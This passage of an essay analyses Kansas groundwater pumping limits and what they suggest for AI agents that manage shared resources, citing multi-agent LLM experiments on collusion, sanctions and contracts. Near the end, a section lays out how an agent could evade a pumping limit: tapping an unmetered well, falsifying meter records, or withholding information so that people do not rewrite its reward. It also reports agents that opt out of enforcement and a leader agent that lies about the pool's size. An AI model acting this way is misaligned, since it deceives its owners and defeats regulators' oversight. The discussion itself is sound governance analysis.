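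The main test came twenty years later. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies that had evaluated the principles, some only implicitly, and found the principles well supported. They also proposed splitting three of the eight. One split is useful for groundwater because it separates monitoring the users from monitoring the resource, and a district can read every meter without knowing whether the water table is stable.

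Adopting the features on the list may not make an arrangement last. Ostrom started from arrangements that survived, and a feature they all share may be just as common among those that collapsed. Her failed cases help with this, but there were few of them and she chose them herself. The 2010 review partly shares the problem because it depends on which cases other researchers chose to write up. Ostrom's successful cases were also small, with at most about 15,000 people, while the district in southwest Kansas covers 14 counties.

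Critics objected early on that the list left out politics, culture and justice. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Ostrom responded with a wider framework that added scores of possible factors. This made it easier to describe a single case but harder to combine findings across cases. They call for more careful work on cause and effect. Among the local factors, they consider participation and monitoring particularly important, and they note that monitoring introduced by outsiders also works if the users accept it.

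Western Kansas is a better place than most to study the effects of agreements to pump less, because only some of its irrigators made them and the rest can serve as a comparison. Both groups work under one state's water law, mostly above the same aquifer, and nearly all of the irrigators have meters.

### Sheridan 6

Sheridan 6 is an area of fast groundwater decline in north-western Kansas. Its irrigators proposed limits about 20% below their past use, and the chief engineer approved them on the last day of 2012. Each irrigator got 55 inches of water per acre to use over five years, an average of 11 inches a year, according to Circle of Blue's *With Locals at the Helm, Kansas Charts New Course for Groundwater Management*. They could use more in a dry year and less in a wet one. Livestock operations took a smaller cut. The local manager described support for the plan as strong but not unanimous,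 so some farmers were bound by limits they hadn't wanted.

Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, compared wells under the limits with wells two to five miles outside the boundary. If pumping fell from 100 to 70 inside the boundary and, because of rain, from 100 to 95 outside it, they would attribute a cut of 25 to the limits, not 30. They also allowed for anything that affected all of one farmer's wells in a given year, such as debt or a change of plans. They estimated that the limits cut pumping by 26%, mostly because farmers put less water on the crops they were already growing.

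The comparison may overstate the savings, because irrigators with land on both sides of the boundary could have moved the crops that need the most water outside it. That would reduce pumping inside and increase it outside, and both changes would count as savings.

In *Quantifying irrigation adaptation strategies in response to stakeholder-driven groundwater management*, Deines, Kendall and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to predict how much water irrigators in the area would have pumped from 2013 to 2017 without limits. They estimated that the limits cut pumping by 31%, and used satellite maps of crops and irrigated land to see how farmers had achieved this. Most of the saving again came from lighter watering, with smaller contributions from growing crops that need less water and irrigating less land. The two studies' estimates are similar even though their methods are quite different,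 and both are above the 20% cut that the irrigators had aimed for.

Conserving water doesn't seem to have cost the farmers much. *Unlocking Aquifer Sustainability Through Irrigator-Driven Groundwater Conservation* (Orduna Alegria, Zipper and colleagues, 2024) reports that in its first decade Sheridan 6 beat its targets and cut the rate of depletion by more than half, with no significant effect on net income. Hendricks and Deines are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent check on their earlier work. Sheridan's irrigators neither gained nor lost much, which is closer to what Gisser and Sánchez would have predicted for a large aquifer than to the ten-farm example, where a joint cut of 30% raises every farm's profit by 22%.

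Even with the rate of depletion halved, the aquifer is still shrinking. But other irrigators thought the approach was worth copying, and the northwest district extended limits well beyond Sheridan 6. GMD4's *Request for Renewal of the Greater GMD 4 LEMA* (2022) proposed to continue those wider limits from 2023 to 2027.

### Wichita County

Wichita County, further south, has had binding limits since 2021, and its results appear even better. But the figures come from the district's testimony in favour of renewing the limits, so they present the case favourably.

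| | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Average irrigation, 2009–2015 | 56,845 |
| Limits for 2021–2025, before appeals | 45,248 |
| Average irrigation, 2021–2024 | about 30,000 |
| Pumping that would hold water levels steady, all uses | 31,400–33,600 |
| Proposed limits for 2026–2030 | 50,485 |

Irrigators pumped 47% less in 2021–2024 than in 2009–2015, and 38% less than they were allowed. (The 38% figure implies limits of about 48,600 acre-feet, probably because some irrigators won extra water on appeal.) A consultant for the district estimated how much the farmers of 2009–2015 would have pumped in the weather of 2021–2024, and actual pumping was about 40% lower, so rain doesn't explain the drop. The Kansas Geological Survey attributes it to 28% less water on each irrigated acre and 19% fewer irrigated acres. Water levels fell by about 0.7 feet a year from 1997 to 2015, and by less than 0.1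 feet a year over roughly the last decade.

The binding limits can't have caused all of this, because they began only in 2021 and the decline levelled off around 2015. The county's voluntary conservation programme also began after that, in 2017.

Most irrigators also weren't close to their limits. Of 520 wells and groups of wells, 104 pumped nothing for irrigation in the four years. About half pumped moderately, and only around 30% were on course to have less than a year's allocation left at the end of the five years. Durham and colleagues acknowledge that most wells in the county can no longer pump at their old rates, but they argue that the limits keep the other 30% from pumping more.

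That is reasonable, but the effect seems fairly modest. This group's allocations total about 15,000 acre-feet a year, a 25% cut for most irrigators. If the whole group would otherwise have pumped at its old rate, the limits saved about 5,000 acre-feet a year, or about a fifth of the total drop of nearly 27,000.

The rough calculation leaves out any effect on irrigators who stayed well below their limits. Under the original plan, they could carry all their unused water into the next five-year period, which gave them a reason to save it. Durham and colleagues say that farmers see this water as an emergency supply for a very dry year and hold one another to account.

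Carrying water forward also makes the limits looser. The renewal plan caps the carried-over amount at two years' allocation, but its limits are still at least 50% above the pumping level that would keep the water table steady. The county would therefore rely on irrigators to pump less than they're allowed. The district expects them to keep doing so, and its board has promised to revisit the limits if they don't. The state sent the plan back in March 2026 with required changes, and carryover was one of its concerns. It then scheduled another hearing for 12 October, according to GMD1's *Wichita County LEMA Renewal* (2026).

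### The southwest: a plan under threat

The southwest district, which has the fastest decline and an irrigation economy worth billions of dollars, never adopted such limits. Randy Hayzlett, who sat on the district's board, cast the only vote against the Kansas Water Authority's 2022 recommendation to halt the aquifer's decline. He thought "halt" was too strong a word, as KMUW's *This is the first time the Kansas Water Authority has voted* (2022) reports.

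In 2023 the Kansas legislature passed House Bill 2279, which gave every groundwater management district until July 2024 to identify its problem areas and until July 2026 to produce a plan that reasonably addressed them. If a district failed, the state would write the plan. KCUR (2024) reports that a speaker at a meeting in the town of Sublette told farmers they could find a solution together or have state officials impose one.

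The threat had some effect, and the southwest district proposed substantial cuts for the first time. Its engineer, Trevor Ahring, told more than 200 farmers that stabilising the aquifer over 20 years would take a 27.7% reduction in pumping, according to KCUR's *Kansas farming is critical to the state's economy* (2026). But to protect individual farmers, the district also wanted to limit the cut for any one well to 10%. A permanent 10% limit would put the 27.7% target out of reach. If the limit applied afresh in each five-year period, the total cut could reach 27.1% after three periods and pass the target in the fourth. KCUR doesn't specify which kind of limit the district meant.

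### Who should cut, and by how much?

Farmers at the meeting objected most to using past pumping as the starting point. Roger Holmes, a longtime farmer in the area, said this was unfair to people who had already been careful. He said an inch of water grows about 15 bushels of maize, so a farmer with three inches less than a neighbour would be at a serious disadvantage. Ahring answered that the district couldn't put fairness first and had to look for the least economic harm.

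*Alternative approaches to meet GMD3 Q-Stable targets* (Cameron-Harp, 2025) compares three ways to share out a cut in water use. For example, two equal-sized fields might get 20 and 10 inches of water a year in an area that has to cut its use by a fifth.

| Rule | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 20 | 10 |
| Same maximum depth for everybody | 14 | 10 |
| Same percentage cut for everybody | 16 | 8 |
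| Newest right cut first, if the light user's is newer | 20 | 4 |

Another drawback of the percentage cut, Cameron-Harp points out, is that irrigators who expect more such cuts have a reason to pump as much as they can now, so that the next cut starts from a higher figure.

Suppose the district in the ten-farm example announces that for the next five seasons each farm may pump 70% of what it pumps this season. If the profit maximisers kept pumping 5.71 units each, their limits would be 4 units each and the overdraft would end. But an agent that counts all six seasons equally pumps 7.45 units this season to earn a larger allocation. The limits are then 5.2 units each, so total pumping is 52 units a year instead of 40. Basing the limits only on seasons before the announcement would prevent this, though agents that expected a second round of limits would still have a reason to pump as much as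 they were allowed.

Cameron-Harp suggests giving lighter cuts to irrigators who have used less than their right allows, or combining a percentage cut with a minimum and a maximum depth. Trading could also help, because a farmer whose allocation is too small for irrigated maize could sell it to one who needs only slightly more water to grow it. The trades would have to stay within one part of the aquifer, and somebody would have to check that the seller's well could have pumped the water.

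### The order of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Earl Lewis, the outgoing chief engineer, rejected the southwest district's plan and imposed a state plan. *Action plan issued for southwest Kansas groundwater level declines* (Fortozo, 2026) reports that the order gives each holder of a non-domestic water right in the area a five-year allocation, starting on 1 January 2028. Lewis set the allocations on the day of the order, so heavy pumping in 2027 can't increase them.

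Kansas Press Association's *For decades, Kansas ignored the water crisis out west* (2026), an opinion column, includes interviews with both sides. Lewis said the state had expected a plan that would stabilise water levels within 25 years. The district's plan would have taken 40 to 50 years, long enough to pump some parts of the aquifer dry. The state had returned an earlier version for revision, and Lewis said the district made only minor changes. The district also asked for $10 million for its water-right holders, as compensation or some other incentive.

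Ahring called the order unfair and improper because the state had held no public hearings on it. He also said that the district's plan would have conserved water better than the state's, and that some farmers had received less than 15% of their basic water right.

The claim about conservation is hard to reconcile with a timetable nearly twice as long. The complaint about hearings is stronger. The state plans public meetings to explain the order, but others will already have set the limits by then, though the district had three years to propose its own.

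The average holder in Cameron-Harp's earlier study used only 44% of what the right allowed. For a farm like that, an allocation of 15% would mean pumping about two-thirds less, which could easily end irrigation on much of its land. Some of the smallest allocations may instead belong to wells that hardly pump any more. It's unclear from the complaint alone how many farms face a cut that deep.

In 1992 Kansas limited water use along Walnut Creek, in the centre of the state, to leave more water for streams that feed a wetland called Cheyenne Bottoms. Farmers had no say in the size of the cuts. Some had to spend heavily to adapt, according to KMUW's *30 years ago, these Kansas farmers were told to use less water* (2023), though one of them later thought it had been worth it. *Adapting to Water Restrictions*, by Earnhart and Hendricks, followed 656 groups of water rights over 18 years in an area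 under this type of state order. The restrictions affected holders of older and newer rights differently, and farmers showed little sign of adapting to them.

### What did the work?

| | Sheridan 6 | Wichita County | Southwest, until 2028 | Southwest, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meters on nearly all wells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irrigation only with a water right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
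| Binding limits below past use | Since 2013 | Since 2021 | No | Yes |
| Limits proposed locally | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Decline in water level | Slowed by more than half | Under 0.1 feet a year | 1.66 feet a year, 1996–2025 | Not yet known |

Sheridan 6 and the southwest both have meters and closed membership, so these can't explain why Sheridan 6 did better. Meters and closed membership are probably still necessary. Punjab, which has few meters, regulated planting dates instead of water. If anyone could drill a new well in Sheridan County, newcomers could take whatever the existing irrigators saved.

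The comparison with wells just outside the boundary is good evidence that the Sheridan package worked, and the binding limit is the obvious explanation. But the package also let irrigators spread their water over five years and trade it. The volunteers in Cameron-Harp's earlier study pumped about 12.5% less with five-year budgets alone, so flexibility might account for as much as half of the 26% reduction that Drysdale and Hendricks measured. Nobody has tested a strict yearly limit of the same size in a neighboring area.

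The effect of local consent is even harder to isolate. People agree to limits more readily where they have little to lose, for instance where wells are already failing, as many were in Wichita County. Pumping in such places would probably have fallen anyway. Consent may also have an effect of its own, if farmers who helped write a rule are less inclined to cheat or sue. The state imposed limits without consent at Walnut Creek, but that is a single case, in a wetter part of Kansas.

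The Sheridan irrigators acted more than ten years before the 2023 law, so it can't have influenced them, but they knew that the state could impose limits and had done so at Walnut Creek. In the southwest, a reluctant district did propose cuts because of the law. The district may have doubted that the state would follow through, because no chief engineer had ever ordered mandatory cuts in western Kansas. Other districts now have less reason to doubt that the state will act.

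Replacement water has made limits easier to accept elsewhere, though it isn't on Ostrom's list. The basins around Los Angeles could buy water from distant rivers. In the Angas Bremer basin in South Australia, farmers reduced the strain on their aquifer through cooperation, changes to licences and new infrastructure, but *Post-crisis risk management* (Skinner, Bardsley and Drew) warns that these solutions brought new risks. Sheridan 6 managed without any such supply. The southwest district has hoped for an aqueduct from the Missouri River, and a district that expects new water has less reason to conserve what it has. In 2022 the district trucked 6,000 gallons across the state, at more than a dollar a gallon, to show that water could be moved.

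From 2028, researchers can compare wells just inside the southwest boundary with wells just outside it, as Drysdale and Hendricks did in Sheridan County. If limits that farmers didn't choose save a similar share of water at a similar cost, consent matters less than Ostrom's followers tend to think. The comparison will be imperfect, because the southwest has more water left than Wichita County and more money at stake than Sheridan 6.

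## Do outside rules bind AI agents?

The limits in Kansas bind people, who own the wells and pay the fines. When an AI agent runs the pump, a district can enforce an allocation in two ways. It can make over-pumping impossible, for instance with a valve that closes once the meter reaches the limit, or it can fine the farm afterwards. The fine influences the agent only if its reward accounts for money, whereas the valve works on any agent.

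### A valve or a fine

Suppose valves limit each of the ten farms to 4 units. If every agent would otherwise pump at least that much, total pumping is 40 units, equal to recharge, whatever the agents' rewards. Now suppose the tenth farm has no valve and its agent ignores the limit, while the other nine farms pump 4 units each.

| Agent on the tenth farm | Pumped by that farm | Total pumped | Its crop | Its profit |
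|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent held to 4 units | 4 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Profit maximiser, no valve | 7 | 43 | 59.5 | 29.4 |
| Yield maximiser, no valve | 12 | 48 | 72 | 14.4 |

The profit maximiser gains 5.4 for its farm. If inspectors catch only one such farm in five, the fine has to exceed 27 to deter it. A flat fine of 20 would achieve nothing, because pumping 7 units and risking the fine would still pay. A fine per excess unit has a more gradual effect. With the same inspections, the agent would pump 5.5 units at a fine of 9 per excess unit and stay at 4 units at a fine of 18.

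No fine changes what the yield maximiser does, because its reward counts only the crop. The owner pays the fine. Even before the fine, the owner is 9.6 worse off than if the agent had kept to the limit, so an owner who reads the accounts has good reason to change the agent's reward. But the owner may not notice until the season's bill arrives, and by then the agent has already used the 8 extra units. A fine can deter the agent only if it is part of the agent's reward.

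A valve also enforces a limit that has become wrong. If recharge falls to 30 units and the allocations stay at 4, the farms overdraw by 10 units a year even though they all obey the rule.

### A ban in the prompt

The district or the owner could write the rule into an LLM agent's prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated market to test whether that is enough. An LLM agent runs each of two firms for profit and decides how much of two products to sell. Without outside rules, the agents often divide the market so that each firm dominates one product, which leaves buyers with little competition.

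The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, software checked the public sales figures for signs of a divided market. Penalties for a suspect firm rose from a warning to a fine to suspension, and the firm had ways to return to good standing. Each round, the agents in this group received a notice of their status and the penalties they faced.

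Severe collusion occurred in 50% of games without rules and in 5.6% of games with enforcement. A written ban made no reliable difference.

The condition they give for deterrence is the one that set the fine of 27:

p × S ≥ gain from breaking the rule

where p is the chance that a breach leads to a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. Their enforcement had two advantages that a water district may lack. The software could read every sale, and the agents were trying to make money, so the fines counted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that the same machinery could manage a shared resource, but they tested only the market.

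Written instructions sometimes help. Willis and colleagues got much more restraint from agents by asking for a collective strategy instead of a selfish one. Their wording changed the goal, whereas the ban on collusion kept the goal of profit and added a prohibition that conflicted with it.

### Will agents punish each other?

In many of the arrangements Ostrom studied, users watched and penalised one another. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether LLM agents would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. If everyone contributed everything, all gained, but each agent earned more by holding back.

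Before contributing, an agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the first group could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
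| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people while hardly punishing anyone. Either the threat of punishment was enough, or they would have contributed anyway. The o1-mini agents usually picked the group without sanctions, and one wrote that contributing nothing there would maximise its payoff. An agent that can opt out of enforcement is most likely to do so when it plans to break the rules, so a district has to make its allocations mandatory.

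These models are old, but the results in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) are no more encouraging. Contributions fell slightly when agents could punish each other, and cooperation did not improve at any model size. Agents that contributed more also tended to receive more punishment. Both experiments concern giving to a fund rather than taking from a stock, so agents might behave differently with groundwater. Still, a district that relied on its farms' agents to police each other would be taking a large risk.

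The agents would also need a definite rule to enforce. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulation in which LLM agents share a resource, adopt a group norm, and then judge in words whether the others have complied, without comparing harvests to a numerical limit. Agents would have much less to dispute if they could compare metered use with a set allocation.

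### Contracts between agents

Agents can also bind themselves by contract. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. The contract transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and the transfers always sum to zero.

The ten profit maximisers could agree that each farm pays 3.6 for every unit it pumps, split equally among the other nine. Each would then pump 4 units, pay 14.4, receive 14.4 and keep its profit of 24. The payment per unit equals the externality, as does the charge in the agent's reward, but the other farms receive this payment.

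Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, they maximise their total reward at every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone at any stage of the game. In the proof, the other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none, so the agent proposing it can keep all the reward the contract adds and therefore wants the total to be as large as possible.

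The resulting contract is efficient but very unfair. Without a contract, each farm earns 19.6. The proposer could make the deal conditional on a payment of almost 4.4 from each of the other nine farms, which would give it about 64 and leave them at about 19.6. A designer can limit such payments, but this may reduce the total. The proof also assumes a single proposer and can fail if two agents are allowed to make offers.

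The veto also matters, because if nine farms could sign without the tenth and pump 4 units each, the tenth would do better by staying out.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight learning agents. One of their games, Harvest, resembles the apple game of Perolat and colleagues. Under its contract, an agent that eats an apple with fewer than four others nearby loses up to 10 units of reward, which are shared among the other agents. Most of the contracts worked well. Agents that first practised under random contracts earned at least as much in the complex games as a single controller trained to run every agent. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the field was so large that the agents hardly affected each other and did best without a contract.

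LLM agents can also write contracts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four small games in which selfish play hurts the group, and told each agent to maximise its own points. In one condition, every agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect if they accepted it. In another, they voted on a mediator that would choose for any agent that delegated to it. Scores run from 0, if everybody acts selfishly, to 100, if everybody cooperates.

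| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7 |
| Players meet new partners and see their records | 23–32 |
| Same players meet repeatedly | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contract | 80 |

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who switched to the models that earned most, and the score with contracts rose to almost 100. Willis and colleagues studied large groups without contracts, where the same kind of switching spread selfish strategies. But the games in *CoopEval* have only two or three players and no stock that can run out.

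Software carried out the payments in both sets of experiments. For learning agents, a contract is part of the reward, so, as Christoffersen and colleagues point out, there is no concept of "breaking" it. With ten real farms, someone would still have to read the meters and collect the payments.

### An AI that sets the allocations

An AI system can also make the rules. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained one to divide a common pool among people. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the AI system offers some of it to four players, who choose how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's maximum. Players must return about 71% of what they receive to keep the pool steady, but anyone who considers only the current round keeps everything.

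The allocator learned by practising on simulated players that imitated earlier human players. The researchers then tested it with new people, alongside three fixed schemes. The first experiment had 640 participants in groups of four, and the games could last 40 rounds.

| Scheme | Games that lasted with at least one active player | Games that lasted with all four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
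| Shares proportional to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Learned allocator | 65% | 55% |

Under the proportional scheme, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. The learned allocator also cut such players off, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low. Players' total earnings were about 150% higher under the learned allocator than under the best fixed scheme.

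Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule to imitate it. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is

(pool ÷ 200)²²

When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. At 90% full, the weight on equal shares is down to about 10%. In a second experiment, this rule did about as well as the learned allocator, and players judged it fairer and easier to understand. A retrained allocator later produced slightly higher earnings than the simple rule but spread them less evenly.

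The experiment tested whether people respond to a machine's rule, not whether a rule binds a machine. The allocator also controlled the supply, so no player could take more than it offered. Farmers with their own wells can pump more than they are allocated, and they can't return more water than they took. The most useful idea for a district is probably a rule that responds to the stock. If each farm's allocation were a tenth of the latest recharge estimate instead of a fixed 4 units, it would automatically fall to 3 when the estimate fell to 30.

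### Why a reward always leaves something out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers can't fully avoid the need for outside rules by writing a better reward, for the same reasons that nobody can write a complete employment contract. People drafting a contract can't foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too much, and some things that matter can't be proved to a court. Designers of rewards likewise overlook side effects, run short of time, and care about things that nobody knows how to turn into a number. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore describe wrong rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

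Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would still walk around it, because they would expect to pay for the damage or lose the job if they broke it, and might feel ashamed.

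Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also need norms from outside the reward. They want agents that can predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn, and that count that condemnation against those actions. They don't propose building in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment for injured patients, for example, it may not matter that it breaks a vase on the way. They concede that penalties such as damages and lost work seem hard to transfer to AI. Fining an agent that maximises yield raises the same difficulty.

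The first half of the argument fits groundwater well. Even a reward equal to profit after a charge of 3.6, which covers the cost to the neighbours, does not account for a fall in recharge.

A serious problem with the second half is that the community may not condemn over-pumping. In Punjab, running the pump for another hour was free and normal, and Kansas had an official policy of planned depletion. An agent that predicted its neighbours' reactions perfectly would have kept pumping in either place. Someone first has to set a limit, as a district does when it sets allocations. An agent that understands the limit's purpose could then help by applying it to cases the drafters missed, such as water bought from a neighbour's well.

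Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow a more practical idea from economics. An employer who can measure only part of a job may do better to weaken the incentive for that part. A school may pay teachers a fixed salary because paying by test scores would encourage them to teach to the test. A farm could stop rewarding its agent for any crop above 40, so the agent would have no reason to pump more than 4 units.

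### Who measures, and who is exempt?

An enforced limit depends on covering the biggest users and on measurements that the agents can't alter. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* drops these conditions one at a time. Four LLM agents share a pool worth 120 dollars. What they leave doubles each round, up to the original 120, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds. In the basic version, the agents choose at the same time, and each may take up to 30 dollars a round. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last but has no limit. In the final version, the king also tells the others the pool's size, and may lie.

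The study covers eleven models. For six of them, with five runs each, these are the shares of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

| Version | Average of six models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal agents | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One boss | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| One king | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| One king who reports the pool's size | 13% | 60% | 0% |

Most of the damage came from one agent choosing last or having no limit. Control over the reported pool size mattered less, since the drop from 23% to 13% is a difference of only three runs out of thirty.

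In the ten-farm example, an exempt farm does far less harm than a king could, because one field can use only so much water. It adds 3 units to total pumping if it maximises profit and 8 if it maximises yield. An exempt farm that could sell water or keep buying land would be closer to a king in the harm it could do.

False meter readings could still undermine a fine. If an agent can cut its chance of being caught from 20% to 10% by changing what its meter reports, a fine of 27 costs it only 2.7 on average, and over-pumping becomes profitable again. The district therefore needs meters that the farms' agents can't write to. It also has to measure the water table, because accurate meters on ten wells wouldn't record pumping from an unmetered eleventh.

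Who can impose a pumping limit depends on how the agents are controlled. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents that all answer to one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments without a central authority. A company that ran all ten farms' agents could impose the limit by itself. Ten owners with separate agents would need an agreement or a groundwater district. If anyone may drill, no owner or agreement covers every pump, so the limit has to come from public law.

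### Who can change the rule?

When recharge falls to 30, somebody has to lower the limit from 4 to 3. Suppose the farms' agents vote on the change, each according to its own reward. Ten profit maximisers would all have voted for the original limit of 4, which raised each farm's profit from 19.6 to 24. But they would all reject a limit of 3, because it lowers this season's profit to 22.5 and their reward doesn't include the groundwater stock. Yield maximisers would reject any limit below 12.

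*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, from September 2026, describes a simulated fishery in which LLM agents write the rules. Five agents each need 7 units of fish a round, and one that falls short with no savings left drops out for good. The agents propose rules as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and, if a majority votes for it, applies it every round, so a catch limit restricts fishing automatically, as a valve restricts pumping. Eight models played five games in each condition.

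When the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35, the power to make rules raised the share of games that lasted without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This gain is encouraging, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the supply fell to 28, too little for five agents, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%, or one game out of 40.

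The agents proposed ways to deal with the shortage but rarely approved them. Across all supply levels, about one proposal in six would have removed an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6% of these passed. In a separate test, voters approved the same removal 8% of the time when the preview named the agent, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most understood what they were voting for.

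Under the worst shortage, letting the models reason for longer and adding a starting reserve of 100 units each raised the share of successful games to 27.5%. With the reserve, most of the successful groups kept all five members by sharing it out. Giving one agent the power to pass rules alone raised the success rate only to 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

A district can't remove a farm as easily as these agents could remove a member, but cutting an allocation raises a similar problem, because the farms that would lose water can see how much they will lose. A reserve, or compensation for the farms that lose most, might make a cut easier to pass. Otherwise, someone who isn't judged on this season's harvest needs the power to lower the limit. That person could exempt a favoured farm, so the farms need a way to challenge the decision.

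### When a limit becomes an obstacle

The district's valve limits every agent to 4 units, but an agent's reward still affects how much it would gain by getting around the limit. A profit maximiser would gain 5.4, while a yield maximiser would gain 32 because its crop would rise from 40 to 72.

An agent that can only open and close one valve cannot act on this incentive. An LLM agent with access to the farm's accounts and email could act on it by drawing on an unmetered well, buying a neighbour's allocation or changing the meter's records. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a subtler possibility, in which an agent that expects people to rewrite its reward withholds information to prevent the change. Such an agent might not report that the water table has dropped. None of the experiments above gave an irrigation agent a real limit and real ways around it, so how often agents would do any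 of these things is unknown.

A charge in the reward would reduce the agent's incentive to bypass the valve. If the reward is yield minus 8 for each unit drawn, the agent scores highest by drawing only 4 units, so it gains nothing by bypassing the valve. If the owner won't add the charge, the district has to rely on keeping its meters and valves out of the agent's reach.

Some ways around a limit are legal. Irrigators in Wichita County can appeal for more water, and an LLM agent could easily write an appeal every season. If every farm had such an agent, the district's board might need to limit appeals too.

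## Can the reward count everyone who depends on the resource?

If an agent's reward included the neighbours' profits, the agent would lose reward by over-pumping even without a valve or a fine. In its simplest form, a multi-stakeholder reward is a weighted sum:

reward = own payoff + α₁ × payoff of party 1 + α₂ × payoff of party 2 + …

A weight of 0 leaves a party out. A weight of 1 counts its gains and losses as fully as the owner's.

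### Sum, product or worst-off

Adding up payoffs is only one way to combine them. Suppose two farms share 8 units of water that cost nothing to pump. Farm A earns 3 per unit, and farm B, on poorer soil, earns 1. Three common rules split the water in three different ways:

| Rule: make this as large as possible | Water for A | Water for B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the payoffs | 8 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
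| The product of the payoffs | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| The lowest payoff | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives the usual names. The sum of the payoffs is utilitarian welfare. The product is Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and the lowest payoff is egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls. Some rules mix these, such as adding up the payoffs with a larger weight on whoever is worse off. In this example, such a rule gives farm A everything until the weight on the poorer farm passes 3, then switches to equal payoffs.

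A common default is to add up the users' utilities, which is how *The Sign Estimator* (2025) treats training a language model on human feedback. A designer who picks no rule for combining utilities still gets an outcome, and it may have a low total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a game in which two players could earn 6 between them, but earn 2 if each plays its best response to the other. A designer who asks only for agents that "reach equilibrium" is therefore asking for the outcome that earns 2.

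If ten identical farms are treated alike, all three rules give each farm 4 units. The choice of rule matters when some farms have better soil or deeper wells than others.

### The ten farms with considerate agents

Suppose every agent adds the other farms' profits to its own. If A is the sum of its weights on the other nine, each farm stops pumping where

12 = (2.1 + 0.1A)w

| What each agent counts | Pumped per farm | Total pumped | Payoff per farm |
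|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 5.71 | 57.1 | 19.6 |
| Own profit, and four of the nine others in full | 4.8 | 48 | 23.0 |
| Own profit, and all nine others at half weight | 4.7 | 47 | 23.3 |
| All ten profits in full | 4 | 40 | 24 |
| All ten yields in full | 12 | 120 | −72 |

When the reward counts all nine neighbours at half weight, the farms get most of the money they could gain from cooperating, but an overdraft of 7 units remains. Leaving five of the neighbours out of the reward does about as much damage.

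Rewarding an agent for the total yield of all ten farms doesn't change its incentive to pump, because each neighbour's crop depends only on how much water that neighbour pumps. The agent's pumping harms neighbours by raising their cost of lifting water, which the total yield doesn't include.

A farm does badly if its agent counts all ten farms' profits while the other nine agents count only their own. That agent pumps 1.1 units, and its farm's payoff drops from 19.6 to 6.5. The other agents respond to the cheaper water by pumping 5.9 units each, so total pumping falls only to 54.6. The other nine farms gain 14.6 altogether, about 1.6 each, which is barely more than the 13.1 that the first farm gives up.

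Full weight also fails to protect the stock. If recharge falls to 30 units, the ten agents still pump 40, because nobody's payoff includes the water left in the ground.

### Considering whoever comes next

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built a reward of this kind for an agent that works alone and then leaves the place to others. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra

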